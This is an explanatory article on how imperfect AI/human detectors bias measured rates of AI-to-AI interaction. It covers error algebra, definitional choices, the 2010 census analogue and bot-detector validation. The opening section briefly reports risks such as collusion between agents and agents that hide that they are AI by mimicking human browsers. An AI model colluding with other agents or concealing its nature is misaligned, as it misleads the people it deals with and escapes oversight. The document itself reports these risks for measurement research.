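# Bias in measured AI-to-AI interaction rates when both parties are classified by an imperfect detector

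## How an AI-to-AI interaction is counted

An AI-to-AI interaction is a contact in which both parties are AI systems, such as one automated account answering another on a social network or an AI code reviewer commenting on a program that an AI coding agent wrote. Researchers can seldom see directly whether a party is an AI, so they use a detector, which is a program or set of rules that labels each party as AI or human from its text, timing or account details. They then count the contacts in which the detector labels both parties as AI. Because the count depends on both labels, a detector error about either party can make it wrong.

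When one account posts a question about repairing a bicycle and a second account replies, the reply is one interaction, meaning one recorded contact between two parties. The two accounts are its endpoints. The detector examines each endpoint and may flag it as AI, rightly or wrongly. The researcher counts the interaction as AI–AI only if the detector flags both endpoints. The measured AI–AI rate, written t_AA, is the number of interactions counted this way divided by the total number of interactions.

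The reply also has a true pair type, regardless of how the detector classifies the two parties. This type is AI–AI, mixed (one AI and one human) or human–human. The shares of the three types in a dataset are e_AA, e_AH and e_HH, which sum to 1. The researcher wants to know e_AA but observes t_AA.

Researchers must define an interaction before they run any detector, and their definition affects the count. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of how AI agents treat one another, counts a post that names three other agents as three messages. In one episode, 28% of the 7,711 posts named another agent, and those roughly 2,160 posts yielded 3,055 messages. Counting posts instead of messages would have lowered the total by about 30%, even though every party was a known AI agent and detector error played no part.

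People want to know the rate of AI-to-AI interaction because some hazards only arise when AI systems interact with each other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes collusion between agents, and errors that are tolerable in one system but compound across a network. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), some of these risks are absent when agents work alone. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) measured one such effect among German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They found that in markets with two or three stations, profit margins rose only if every station adopted the software. How widely this effect applies depends on how many local markets consist entirely of adopters. The researchers had no list of adopters, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes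 in each station's pricing behaviour, which makes their method a detector too.

A rate of AI–AI contact measures exposure, the number of occasions on which the effects of such contact could occur, not how often they do. The rate also matters for testing, because organisations may build and evaluate an agent on the assumption that it will deal with a person. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that this assumption will erode as customers and suppliers send their own agents. According to The Indian Express' *What a group of AI agents talked about*, AI agents still deal mainly with people, one at a time, but are beginning to work with each other.

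Counting AI-to-AI interactions requires guessing which parties are AI, because few agents disclose it by default. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 deployed agents, and 21 of them have no documented default practice of disclosing that they are AI. Six send websites browser strings like Chrome's, so their visits resemble a person's. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that nobody can enforce disclosure, since an undeclared agent can use the interface meant for people.

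### One endpoint at a time

Two probabilities describe a detector's errors. Sensitivity, s, is the probability that it flags an AI endpoint. The false positive rate, f, is the probability that it flags a human endpoint. The detector's discrimination is J = s − f, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for a useless one that flags AI and human endpoints at the same rate.

The remaining quantity, endpoint prevalence (q), is a property of the data. It is the true share of endpoints that are AI. Endpoints are counted per interaction, so an account that takes part in a thousand interactions supplies a thousand endpoints. An AI–AI interaction has two AI endpoints and a mixed one has one, so q = e_AA + e_AH/2.

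The detector flags a fraction s of the AI endpoints and a fraction f of the human ones. The measured share of AI endpoints, m, is the sum:

m = s·q + f·(1 − q)

Suppose the detector flags 90% of AI endpoints (s = 0.90) and 5% of human ones (f = 0.05), and 2% of all endpoints are AI (q = 0.02). The measured share is then m = 0.018 + 0.049 = 0.067, or 6.7%. In 10,000 interactions there are 20,000 endpoints, of which 400 are AI and 19,600 are human. The detector flags 360 of the AI endpoints and 980 of the human ones, so 73% of the 1,340 flagged endpoints are human. Human endpoints outnumber AI endpoints by 49 to 1, so the 5% error rate produces more flags than the 90% detection rate.

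The same relation can be written as m = f + J·q. With no AI endpoints, the detector would still label 5% of endpoints as AI, and each additional percentage point of true prevalence raises m by only 0.85 points. The overcount therefore shrinks as q grows. For this detector, it reaches zero when AI systems make up one third of endpoints. Above that share, misses outnumber false alarms and m falls below q.

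This analysis assumes that s and f are the same at every endpoint, which may not be true in real data. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, looked for pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program) that an AI agent had written and an AI tool had reviewed. Their detector used a list of signatures, which were set phrases or links that an agent leaves in its text and account names that only its vendor controls. The major reviewing tools post under such accounts, so the signatures miss few of them. Authoring agents often work through a person's account and may leave no trace in the text, so the signatures miss many more. When miss rates differ this much between the two roles, the relation for m holds for authors and reviewers separately, each with its own s and f.

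Knowing m is not enough to determine t_AA either, because m describes individual endpoints, and the AI–AI rate also depends on how often both endpoints of the same interaction are flagged.

### Several rates under one name

"The AI-to-AI rate" may refer to several different fractions, so reported rates could differ even with a perfect detector. *Social bots sour activist sentiment without eroding engagement* (Li, Vásárhelyi and Vedres, 2024) examined Twitter traffic about the Extinction Rebellion climate protests of late 2019. In that traffic, the same bot-to-bot reposts made up 35% of all reposts and 71% of the reposts made by bots.

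The definitions give different results even in a network of four accounts, where A and B are AI systems and C and D are people. A and B interact twice, B and C six times, and C and D twelve times, for a total of twenty interactions.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all interactions that are AI–AI (e_AA) | 2 of 20 | 10% |
| Share of interactions with any AI party that are AI–AI | 2 of 8 | 25% |
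| Share of AI parties' interactions that go to other AIs | 4 of 10 AI endpoints | 40% |
| Average over AI parties | A: 2 of 2; B: 2 of 8 | 62.5% |
| Distinct pairs of accounts that are AI–AI | A–B, out of A–B, B–C, C–D | 1 of 3 |

The 40% is four AI endpoints out of ten. A supplies two of the ten and B eight, and each of the two AI–AI interactions counts twice in the numerator, once from A's side and once from B's. *Overall Behavioural Index (OBI) For Measuring Segregation* (2021) writes this quantity as 2P_AA/(2P_AA + P_AB), where P_AA is the share of links inside group A and P_AB is the share that cross to the other group. In this report's notation it is e_AA/q, or 0.10/0.25. Omitting the doubling gives the 25% in the row above, an easy mistake that is hard to spot in a published figure.

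Averaging over parties gives A, with two contacts, the same weight as B, with eight. Berry, Sirianni and colleagues (2020), in *Going beyond accuracy*, prefer this sort of average because very active members cannot dominate it. For each member of a group, they divide the number of neighbours inside the group by the total number of neighbours, then average the results over the group. Their formula counts neighbours rather than contacts, so B's six exchanges with C have the same weight as its two with A. By this formula, the four-account network scores 75%.

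Network researchers also use the fraction of links that join two parties of the same type, which Saxena, Kumar and Meena (2025) call edge homophily in *Homophily in Complex Networks*. In the toy network this fraction is 70%, and almost all of those same-type links are human–human.

Some denominators include activity that is not interaction. One of the measures of human contact with bots in *Red Bots Do It Better* (2019) divides people's replies to bots and reposts of bots by everything people did on the platform, including original posts. Counting distinct pairs of accounts can also greatly reduce the totals. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) drew 68,207 ordered pairs from 447,043 comments, though 39% of the comments had no named author.

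The right measure depends on the concern. To learn how often an AI system's mistakes reach another AI system that might repeat them, one would look at the share of AI parties' interactions that are with other AI systems. Collusion requires partners, possibly the same ones repeatedly, so the number of distinct pairs and the number of contacts within each pair are more informative for studying it. The share of all interactions that are AI-to-AI describes the platform as a whole, and it can be tiny even when AI systems deal almost exclusively with one another.

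In code review, the measured rate depends heavily on what counts as an interaction. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb identified 2,830,284 AI-written pull requests and found at least one AI review on 8.8% of them. The figure drops to 1.6% if the reviewer must be a different product from the author. They focus on this smaller group because a product that reviews its own output may just be running one built-in workflow. The group contains 45,269 pull requests but 47,259 author–reviewer pairs, because several products can review the same pull request.

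*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) covers 33,596 AI-written pull requests in repositories with at least 100 GitHub stars, a measure of popularity. AI tools were the only reviewers on 59% of the pull requests that received any review. Most received none, so these cases make up 23% of all the pull requests. Counting every pull request that at least one AI tool reviewed, with or without people, raises the share of reviewed pull requests to 90%. AI tools wrote 72% of the individual review comments. Dividing the number of pull requests with any AI review by the number of all AI-written pull requests, as was done for the 8.8% above, gives 35%. Both figures use the same definition, so the definition can't explain the difference between them. The two studies cover different repositories and identify AI differently, and these counts can't separate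 the two causes.

### What "AI" means at an endpoint

The definitions of s and f assume that each endpoint either is or is not an AI, but researchers use "AI endpoint" in at least three senses. It can mean an automated account, which software operates; a machine-written message, whoever sent it; or an agent that acted without a person prompting the action. A student who pastes a chatbot's answer into a forum sends a machine-written message from an ordinary human account. An account that a script uses to repost a newspaper's headlines is automated, but people wrote the text. If an agent's owner dictates a post, the account is automated and the post may be machine-written, but the agent did not act unprompted.

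Published studies use all three meanings. Li and colleagues looked for automated accounts. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, estimated how much of each scientific paper and peer review came from a language model and labelled a text machine-assisted if the estimate exceeded 15%. Li looked for accounts on Moltbook, a forum reserved for AI agents, that posted on the regular schedule of an agent running without human direction, and found this pattern in only 15.3% of the accounts with enough posts to classify. An interaction can be AI–AI under one of these meanings and human–human under another, even if the detector makes no errors.

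Partial human direction is a further problem because it varies by degree, while the label is yes or no. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own yes/no classification, noting that many people use automation to save time without being bots. On GitHub, Duma and colleagues classed 28% of the comments that people left on AI-written pull requests as instructions to an AI agent, such as an order to fix a failed test. The figure for human-written pull requests, in a narrower set of repositories, was under 2%. A review thread of that kind has AI on both sides and a person giving instructions. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb's data contain only the AI reviews, so they warn that AI on both sides of a pull request does not imply that people were absent.

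A researcher can choose a cut-off on the scale and report it, but s and f then apply only to that cut-off. A review that is 20% machine text counts as AI under a 15% cut-off and as human under a 25% one, so a detector validated against the first cut-off has unknown error rates against the second.

For the third meaning, action without human prompting, it may be impossible to check the detector from public data. Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behind the Prompt* that for any post an agent might produce by itself, its owner could have written a private instruction that yields the same post at the same time, so text, timing and votes cannot establish which happened. They call this a conjecture and allow exceptions, such as an agent that responds to breaking news faster than a person could type an instruction. Their argument rules out certainty about single posts, but dictated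 and undictated posts may still differ on average, and a detector that uses this difference could have J well above zero. Measuring its J, however, would require seeing the owners' instructions.

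## What happens when the errors at the two ends are independent

Errors in the two labels are independent if, once the true types of both parties are fixed, an error about one party makes an error about the other neither more nor less likely. In this simplest case, the probabilities s and f are the same whoever the other party is. Real errors are often correlated within a pair, as a later section discusses, but the count can be badly wrong even when errors are independent.

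### The three-term formula

In an AI–AI interaction, the detector flags each endpoint with probability s, so it flags both with probability s². These interactions make up a share e_AA of the data, so they add s²·e_AA to the measured rate.

A mixed interaction is counted as AI-to-AI if the detector correctly flags the AI party, with probability s, and wrongly flags the human, with probability f. Mixed interactions therefore add s·f·e_AH to the count. The term needs no factor of two because e_AH already includes both replies from people to AI systems and replies from AI systems to people.

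A human–human interaction enters only if the detector raises two false alarms, which happens with probability f². Adding the three contributions gives

t_AA = s²·e_AA + s·f·e_AH + f²·e_HH

*Estimating group properties in online social networks with a classifier* (Berry, Sirianni and colleagues, 2018) gives the same three coefficients as the top row of a matrix that converts true shares of ties into measured ones. The paper covers groups defined by traits such as gender and age, but the algebra is the same for any two types. If the two roles in an interaction have different error rates, as authors and reviewers of code do, each coefficient becomes a product of one author rate and one reviewer rate, and the mixed term splits in two according to which party is the AI.

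Counting pairs squares the detector's error rate only for human–human interactions. With f = 0.05, the detector wrongly counts one in 400 of these as AI–AI, although it misclassifies one in 20 human endpoints. For AI–AI interactions, the success rate is squared. A detector that finds 90% of AI endpoints finds 81% of AI–AI pairs, so the share it misses rises from 10% to 19%. The detector counts a mixed interaction when it correctly flags the AI and wrongly flags the human, which has probability s·f. With the running example's rates, this is 0.045, or about one in 22, so a mixed interaction is 18 times as likely as a human–human one to be counted.

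### Rare AI: a count 11 times too high

In the running example, s = 0.90, f = 0.05 and 2% of endpoints are AI. Under the random-mixing benchmark, where the two parties' types are independent, the true AI–AI rate is 0.02² = 0.0004. One million interactions then divide as follows.

| Pair type | True number | Chance that the detector flags both ends | Number counted as AI–AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI–AI | 400 | 0.81 | 324 |
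| Mixed | 39,200 | 0.045 | 1,764 |
| Human–human | 960,400 | 0.0025 | 2,401 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 4,489 |

The measured rate is 0.004489, about 11 times the true rate. Only 324 (7%) of the 4,489 pairs counted as AI-to-AI really are. Of the 4,165 false ones, 58% are two humans and 42% are a human and an AI.

Under random mixing, the true types at the two ends are independent. If the errors are independent too, so are the flags, and t_AA equals m². The measured share of AI endpoints was 6.7%, so t_AA is 0.067², or 0.004489. The detector overcounted AI endpoints by a factor of 3.35, so it overcounts AI-to-AI pairs by a factor of 3.35², or about 11.2. Only 27% of flagged endpoints are AI, so only 0.27², or about 7%, of pairs with two flags are AI-to-AI.

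Mixed interactions produce more false pairs than human–human ones when the prevalence q exceeds f/(2s + f), which is 2.7% for this detector. At q = 0.05, mixed interactions produce 4,275 false pairs per million and human–human interactions produce 2,256, so considering only cases where two people are both mistaken for machines would miss most of the false pairs.

A larger sample narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value, 0.0045, but does not remove the bias. In simulations by Berry and colleagues, tripling the sample from 1,000 to 3,000 hardly changed the error of the uncorrected estimates.

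The overcount also makes trends look weaker. If AI's share of endpoints doubled from 2% to 4%, the true AI–AI rate under random mixing would quadruple, but the measured rate would rise by only 57%, because most of the pairs counted at 2% were false. Published studies do report measured rates of this size. Sharma and colleagues found AI assistance on both sides in 168 of 27,859 paper–review pairs from one conference, or 0.6%.

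### Common AI: a count half as high as it should be

Now suppose that AI systems make up 90% of endpoints and that the detector finds only 70% of them, with the same 5% false positive rate. Under random mixing, 81% of interactions are AI–AI, 18% are mixed and 1% are human–human. Their contributions to the measured rate are 0.49 × 0.81 = 0.3969, 0.035 × 0.18 = 0.0063 and 0.0025 × 0.01 = 0.000025. These sum to about 0.40, compared with a true rate of 0.81.

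In this case, more than 98% of the counted pairs are genuine. Inspecting counted pairs can reveal false ones but not missed ones, so a researcher who checked a few hundred would find almost no mistakes and might well conclude that the count was sound, even though it missed half of the genuine pairs.

Sensitivities of 70% or below are not hard to find. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested a detector called Binoculars on a multilingual benchmark and measured a sensitivity of 0.151 on non-English text. They decided against running it on non-English pages. If it were used to count AI–AI exchanges in those languages, it would find about 2% of them (0.151² ≈ 0.023).

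Even strong detectors lose sensitivity on text that people draft and AI systems then rewrite. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked general-purpose language models to judge who had written a document. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of fully AI-written texts but, in a smaller sample, only 79% of texts in which a model had written or polished a person's ideas. Squaring 0.79 gives 0.62, so a count of exchanges between two such texts would miss 38% of them. Part of this shortfall arises because the benchmarks define any text that has passed through a model as AI prose, even though the lightest edits in one of them changed a median of 2% of the words.

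### Where the two errors cancel

Between the overcount at 2% and the undercount at 90% there must be a prevalence at which the count comes out right. Under random mixing t_AA = m² and e_AA = q², so the two agree when m = q. Substituting m = s·q + f·(1 − q) and solving for q gives the break-even prevalence:

q = f/(1 − s + f)

For s = 0.90 and f = 0.05, the break-even AI share is 0.05/0.15, or one third, at which the count of individual AI endpoints is also correct. The AI–AI count is too high when the AI share is below one third and too low when it is above. With s = 0.70 and the same f, the break-even share falls to one seventh.

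A detector with the same error rate for both types (1 − s = f) measures their shares correctly when each type is half of the population, and otherwise overstates the minority's share. Berry and colleagues simulated a 20% minority with a 20% error rate for each group, and the measured minority share rose to around 30%. With those rates and random mixing, the formula gives a measured rate of ties within the minority of 10% of all ties, compared with a true rate of 4%.

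At the break-even point, the total is correct but some of the counted pairs are false. With the running detector and q at one third, the true and measured rates of AI–AI interaction are both 11.1%, yet 19% of the counted pairs are false. The total is still correct because the detector missed an equal number of real pairs. Anyone who uses the counted pairs to study, for instance, what AI systems talk about among themselves will also be reading a good deal of conversation involving humans.

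Homophily, the excess of same-type interactions over random mixing, greatly lowers the break-even. It adds AI–AI pairs for the detector to miss and removes mixed pairs, which are the easiest to miscount as AI–AI. The running example is repeated below, per million interactions, with AI still at 2% of endpoints but with different pairings.

| Who the AI systems interact with | True AI–AI pairs | Measured AI–AI pairs |
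|---|---|---|
| Only people | 0 | 4,200 |
| Anyone, at random | 400 | 4,489 |
| Other AIs at half of AI endpoints | 10,000 | 11,425 |
| Only other AIs | 20,000 | 18,650 |

The measured rate falls from 11 times the true rate to 14% above it when half of the AI endpoints face another AI, and to slightly below it under complete segregation. In general, the count is correct when missed pairs equal false ones: (1 − s²)·e_AA = s·f·e_AH + f²·e_HH. Complete segregation eliminates mixed pairs, so the break-even AI share, at which the count is correct, is f²/(1 − s² + f²), or 1.3% for this detector. It would be about 4% if half of all interactions were strictly within type and the other half mixed at random. If AI systems avoid one another, it rises above one third.

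The first two rows of the table show that if no AI systems on a platform interacted with each other, the detector would still count 4,200 AI–AI interactions per million, only 6% fewer than with random mixing. A measured rate near 0.0045 from this detector is therefore very weak evidence that any AI-to-AI interaction took place.

### Does requiring two flags make the count conservative?

Requiring two positive labels produces an overcount here, although many people would expect a lower bound because the standard seems strict. That expectation comes from work on single texts, where raising the threshold does reduce false accusations. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), for example, calls a detector score of 0.9 a conservative threshold because it leaves very little chance of flagging a human text.

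Applying the argument to pairs requires two assumptions besides independence: that an interaction that is not AI–AI is counted as such only if the detector makes two separate mistakes, and that double mistakes are rare. If both hold, false pairs are negligible but missed pairs are not, so the measured rate must be lower than the true rate.

The first premise fails for mixed interactions, where one mistake is enough to produce a false AI–AI count. The second is true, since double mistakes occur in only one in 400 human–human interactions, but they should be compared with the AI–AI interactions that the researcher is trying to count. In the running example, there are six double mistakes for every real AI–AI pair. Moving from single endpoints to pairs cuts the false positives about 12-fold, from 4.9% of endpoints to 0.42% of interactions, but it cuts the true share 50-fold, from 2% to 0.04%.

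If f is exactly zero, the measured rate is s² times the true rate and can never exceed it. The best current detectors come close to this on favourable material. Desai and colleagues tested Gemini 4 Carbon on 9,687 English documents known to be human, and it flagged one. With s = 0.97 and f = 0.0001, the break-even prevalence is 0.3%. At q = 0.02, such a detector would report 380 AI–AI pairs per million against a true 400, and nearly all of those reported would be real. The commercial detector Pangram 4.1 flagged none of the same documents, but that result is still compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 0.03%, at which the break-even would be 1%.

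This result is sensitive to small changes in the false-positive rate, f. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 newly published news articles that Pangram labelled human. Some of these may be AI-written articles that Pangram missed, as the researchers point out. If they are real errors, then f = 0.005, the break-even prevalence rises to 14%, and a prevalence of 2% yields 590 measured pairs per million, which is nearly 50% too high. Mixed interactions account for 190 of the false pairs, and human–human interactions for only 24. With a good detector, most false pairs therefore come from mixed interactions, which the first premise leaves out.

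Older detectors of automated accounts fell far short of this standard. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022) tested Botometer, a widely used Twitter bot detector, on groups of accounts whose nature was known. At the usual threshold, it misclassified 12% of Nobel laureates and 47% of members of the US Congress as bots, and 36% of one set of known bots as people. With f = 0.12, s = 0.64 and a 2% prevalence, the measured bot–bot rate is 43 times the true rate. With f = 0.47, the tool would classify 22% of exchanges between two members of Congress as conversations between bots. Laureates and politicians are not typical users, so neither figure is a safe value of f for Twitter as a whole, but they show that requiring both accounts to be flagged offers little protection when the detector is unreliable.

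### What a stricter threshold does

Raising the score threshold for classifying a party as AI lowers both s and f, so all three coefficients fall, some much faster than others. The next table shows the running example under two stricter settings, both invented, again per million interactions, of which 400 are truly AI–AI.

| s | f | Real pairs counted | Mixed | Human–human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
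| 0.90 | 0.05 | 324 | 1,764 | 2,401 | 4,489 |
| 0.80 | 0.01 | 256 | 314 | 96 | 666 |
| 0.60 | 0.002 | 144 | 47 | 4 | 195 |

Cutting f to a fifth divides the human–human term by 25 and the mixed term by nearly 6, while the real pairs fall by only about a fifth, so the share of counted pairs that are real rises from 7% to 38%. The strictest setting raises that share to 74%, but the total is then less than half of what it should be. The total equals the correct value of 400 at some setting between the second and third, but the counts alone are not enough to identify that setting.

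For this reason, repeating an analysis at a stricter threshold is a weaker check than it seems. In their study of climate protest on Twitter, Li and colleagues raised the Botometer cut-off from 0.65 to 0.75, and the share of people's reposts that originated from bots fell from 54% to 45%. The stricter cut-off may have removed false positives, missed real bots, or both. Even if the share had stayed the same, it could have been wrong at both cut-offs.

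Telling these apart requires s and f at each threshold, and f is much easier to estimate. Text from before late 2022 is almost certainly human-written, so the share of it that a detector flags is a direct estimate of f. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) estimates f this way for two detectors at a range of thresholds, using essays submitted before the release of ChatGPT. The false positive rates were very low when only texts labelled as AI outright were counted. Including texts labelled "mixed" raised the rates, much more for Pangram than for the other detector. The study could not estimate missed cases from its own data, because nobody knew which later applicants had used AI. In the pair formula, knowing f alone puts an upper limit on the false pairs, since s cannot exceed 1, but it does not show how many real pairs are missing.

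### A precedent: same-sex couples in the US census

Government statisticians faced this problem in the 2010 US census. The form recorded each person's sex and relationship to the householder, and the Census Bureau identified same-sex couples by combining the two partners' answers. Same-sex couples, like AI–AI interactions, were a rare type of pair inferred from two separate labels.

The 2010 census counted 901,997 same-sex couple households. O'Connell and Feliz (2011), in *Same-sex Couple Household Statistics from the 2010 Census*, checked the recorded sexes against first names. They treated a partner's recorded sex as a mistake if at least 95% of people with that name were of the other sex. Removing couples with such mistakes left 646,464, so 28% of the original count were probably different-sex couples whose forms had the wrong sex marked.

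The errors fell very unevenly on married and unmarried couples.

| | Married | Unmarried |
|---|---|---|
| Same-sex couples counted | 349,377 | 552,620 |
| After the name check | 131,729 | 514,735 |
| Share of the count that was false | 62% | 7% |
| Different-sex couples | 56.5 million | 6.8 million |
| False same-sex couples per 1,000 different-sex couples | 3.9 | 5.6 |

The bottom row shows that married and unmarried couples made mistakes at nearly the same rate, with the unmarried ones making slightly more if anything, so accuracy doesn't explain the difference between the two counts. The relative sizes of the groups do. There were about 430 different-sex married couples for every same-sex one, but only 13 to one among the unmarried, so the errors greatly inflated the count of same-sex married couples and barely changed the count of same-sex unmarried couples. The Census Bureau gave this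 explanation when it published the revised figures, saying that the large group's mistakes artificially inflate the small group.

One error is enough to create a false same-sex couple. If the form of a married man and woman records the woman as male, the couple appears to be two men. If it records both sexes wrongly, they still appear to be a man and a woman. Kreider and Lofquist (2015), in *Matching survey data with administrative records*, confirmed this pattern by comparing census answers with Social Security records. Of 306,587 couples recorded in the census as same-sex and married, 72.5% had exactly one partner whose sex disagreed with the Social Security records, and 0.2% had two. The 72.5% share of false couples is higher than the 62% from the name check, which could not detect errors for people with ambiguous names.

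A single mistake can turn a different-sex couple into a false same-sex couple, just as it can turn a mixed interaction into a false AI-to-AI one. Human–human interactions need two mistakes, which makes false matches much rarer. The census error of 3.9 per 1,000 couples implies that about 2 people in 1,000 had the wrong sex on the form. If a false couple had required two such mistakes, the 56.5 million different-sex marriages would have produced around 200 false couples instead of 217,648. AI detectors can easily lose this advantage, however, because their error rates may be much higher than those of a census form. With a false positive rate of 5%, a detector would misclassify 2.5 per 1,000 human–human interactions as AI-to-AI, not far below the 3.9 per 1,000 that distorted the count of same-sex married couples.

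The false couples distorted comparisons between states and over time, as well as totals. In the original figures, a band of southern states from Georgia to New Mexico was above the national average for same-sex married couples, although none of those states allowed such marriages. After the name check, all of them fell below it. O'Connell and Feliz traced much of the regional error to a form that interviewers used at households which had not replied by post. Its layout made wrong marks more likely, and it produced about 10 false couples per 1,000 different-sex ones, compared with 3 for the postal form. Between 2000 and 2010, the raw counts of same-sex married couples grew by 38% and the corrected estimates by 197%, because an estimated 83% of the 2000 count was false.

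According to the Census Bureau's *Same-Sex Couples Made Up 1.7% of All Coupled Households* (2023), the Bureau changed the question for the 2020 census to offer separate answers for a same-sex spouse, an opposite-sex spouse and the two kinds of unmarried partner, and the electronic version automatically checked that the answer agreed with the recorded sexes. A single wrong mark now contradicts another answer on the same form, so the Bureau can detect it. An AI detector's two labels can't be checked against each other in this way, because any combination of them is possible.

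## Why accuracy on accounts is not accuracy on interactions

The s and f in the pair formula are averages over endpoints, so an account counts once for each interaction it takes part in. Developers usually test account detectors on a list of accounts and count each account once. The two ways of counting give the same error rate only if the detector is as accurate on busy accounts as on quiet ones.

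### How a 2% error rate becomes 30%

Suppose 1,000 people on a platform supply 100,000 endpoints, and a detector wrongly flags 20 of these people. Its false positive rate over accounts is 2%. But those 20 are the most active people, with 1,500 endpoints each, while the other 980 average about 71. The detector therefore mislabels 30,000 of the 100,000 human endpoints, so f is 0.30.

The two rates differ by a simple ratio:

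f = (false positive rate over accounts) × (mean activity of wrongly flagged people) / (mean activity of all people)

In the example, the false positive rate weighted by interactions is 0.02 × 1,500/100 = 0.30. With the account-level rate of q = 0.02, s = 0.90 and random mixing, the pair formula gives a predicted AI–AI rate of 0.14%, 3.5 times the true rate. The measured rate would actually be 9.7%, 243 times the true rate.

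Sensitivity also depends on how active the missed accounts are. If a detector finds 90 out of 100 AI accounts but the ten it misses supply 60% of the AI endpoints, its s is only 0.40. It then finds 16% of AI–AI interactions, not the 81% implied by its 90% sensitivity on accounts. Activity can be more concentrated than this. On Moltbook, four accounts wrote about a third of the comments.

Detectors probably make more errors on people who post a lot. Bot detectors often use an account's number of posts as evidence, so a person who posts all day can resemble a bot. Researchers may also label each message and then classify an account as AI if the detector flagged any of its messages. With a 1% false positive rate per message and independent errors, that rule wrongly flags about 10% of people who write ten messages and 63% of people who write a hundred.

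Detectors can also misclassify quiet accounts more often than active ones, which makes f lower over endpoints than over accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, examined 27 politicians whom Botometer had labelled as bots and found that most had not posted during the study.

Data from Visokay and colleagues can be used to estimate f for the web. They ran two detectors on 1.3 million English pages from before 2022 and grouped the pages by how central their site was in the web's network of links. Open Pangram, a freely available detector, wrongly flagged 7.9% of pages on the most central sites and 2.7% on the least central. The most central sites hold 4% of pages, but a reader who followed links at random would spend 30% of the time on them. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of pages gives an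 f of 3.2%, and weighting by the random reader's time gives 4.7%. For Binoculars, the other detector, the estimates are 3.1% and 3.2%. These estimates are approximate because the weights cover pages in all languages and from later years, but they suggest that uneven activity can raise f considerably for one detector and hardly at all for another.

### Why more data does not help

Random errors in separate measurements tend to cancel as the measurements accumulate. An account-level label is a single measurement that the researcher copies to every interaction involving the account. If the detector mislabels a person who posts 1,500 times, it makes one error, not 1,500 independent ones, and collecting another month of that person's posts only copies the same error to more interactions.

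The usual formulas for uncertainty treat every endpoint as an independent observation, so their intervals are far too narrow. In the example, a flagged share of 30% among 100,000 endpoints gives a 95% interval of 29.7% to 30.3%. But the share depends on which accounts the detector misclassifies, especially among the 20 busy ones.

To measure the real uncertainty, the researcher resamples accounts, drawing 1,000 at random with replacement from the original 1,000, so that some come up more than once and others not at all. The researcher then recalculates the flagged share from all the endpoints of the drawn accounts, and repeats the procedure several thousand times. In this example, 95% of the results would lie between about 20% and 39%, an interval about 30 times as wide as the first.

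For an AI–AI rate, the researcher again draws accounts and keeps an interaction only if both of its accounts were drawn. If one was drawn twice and the other three times, the interaction counts six times. Resampling interactions instead would treat each account's contacts as unrelated and produce the narrow interval again.

Resampling accounts corrects the width of the confidence interval but not its centre, which stays biased if the detector tends to misclassify very active people as machines.

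An account's label also stays fixed partly because researchers run the detector once and save the result. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser queried Botometer every day for three months. At a threshold of 0.76, its label changed at least once for 27% of one group of bots and for 7% of German politicians. Averaging the daily scores would remove this fluctuation, but it would not correct the label of an account that Botometer misjudges every day.

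### Labels on single messages

If a detector labels each message separately and its errors are independent across one person's messages, a false positive rate of 2% per message stays at 2% however unevenly people post. False positives still inflate the AI–AI count, but a few frequent posters can no longer push f to 0.30.

Whether a detector's errors are independent depends on what causes them. The data in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* can be used to test this, because applicants to a master's programme each submitted about five essays. Pangram labelled 2.8% of the 2022 essays as AI or mixed, although they were almost certainly written too early for applicants to have used ChatGPT. If the errors depended only on the applicant, so that the detector flagged all of an applicant's essays or none, about 2.8% of applicants would have had a flagged essay. If the errors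 were independent, about 13% would have. The actual share was 11.9%, so the errors were close to independent.

On websites, however, Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram's false positives clustered by site, which suggests that page templates triggered them. Forum accounts that add the same text to every post could produce the same pattern. Labelling messages separately would then offer little protection against such errors, and the researcher would still need to resample accounts.

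### Bot detectors outside their training data

Researchers have recorded detector errors in practice for longer on Twitter than anywhere else. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser followed 4,134 accounts from March to June 2019 in five datasets: German members of parliament, members of the US Congress, openly labelled bots, German-language bots, and a mixed set that Botometer's developers had used to train the detector. A person could classify most of these accounts at a glance.

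They then reweighted the data so that bots made up 15% of accounts, an estimate for Twitter as a whole, and applied the 0.76 threshold, which an earlier study had used. Botometer found about 20% of the bots, and 41% of the accounts it flagged were people. These figures imply an s of about 0.20 and an f of about 0.025 over accounts. If accounts were equally active and mixed at random, the measured bot–bot rate would be 0.26%, almost nine times lower than the true rate of 2.25%, even though the false positive rate is low.

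Botometer's accuracy also depended on language, even with a score designed to work in any language. A randomly chosen bot scored higher than a randomly chosen American politician 93% of the time, but higher than a German politician only 77% of the time.

Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) traced failures of this kind to the data used to train and test bot detectors, in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*. Detectors often achieved near-perfect accuracy on public collections of labelled accounts, but very simple rules did almost as well. In one collection, checking whether an account had used the word "earthquake" separated people from bots with 98% accuracy, because the human accounts came from a project on natural disasters. According to Walsh, in *Study finds bot detection software isn’t as accurate as it seems*, the team assumed that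 its first result, 99% accuracy from an off-the-shelf model, was a mistake.

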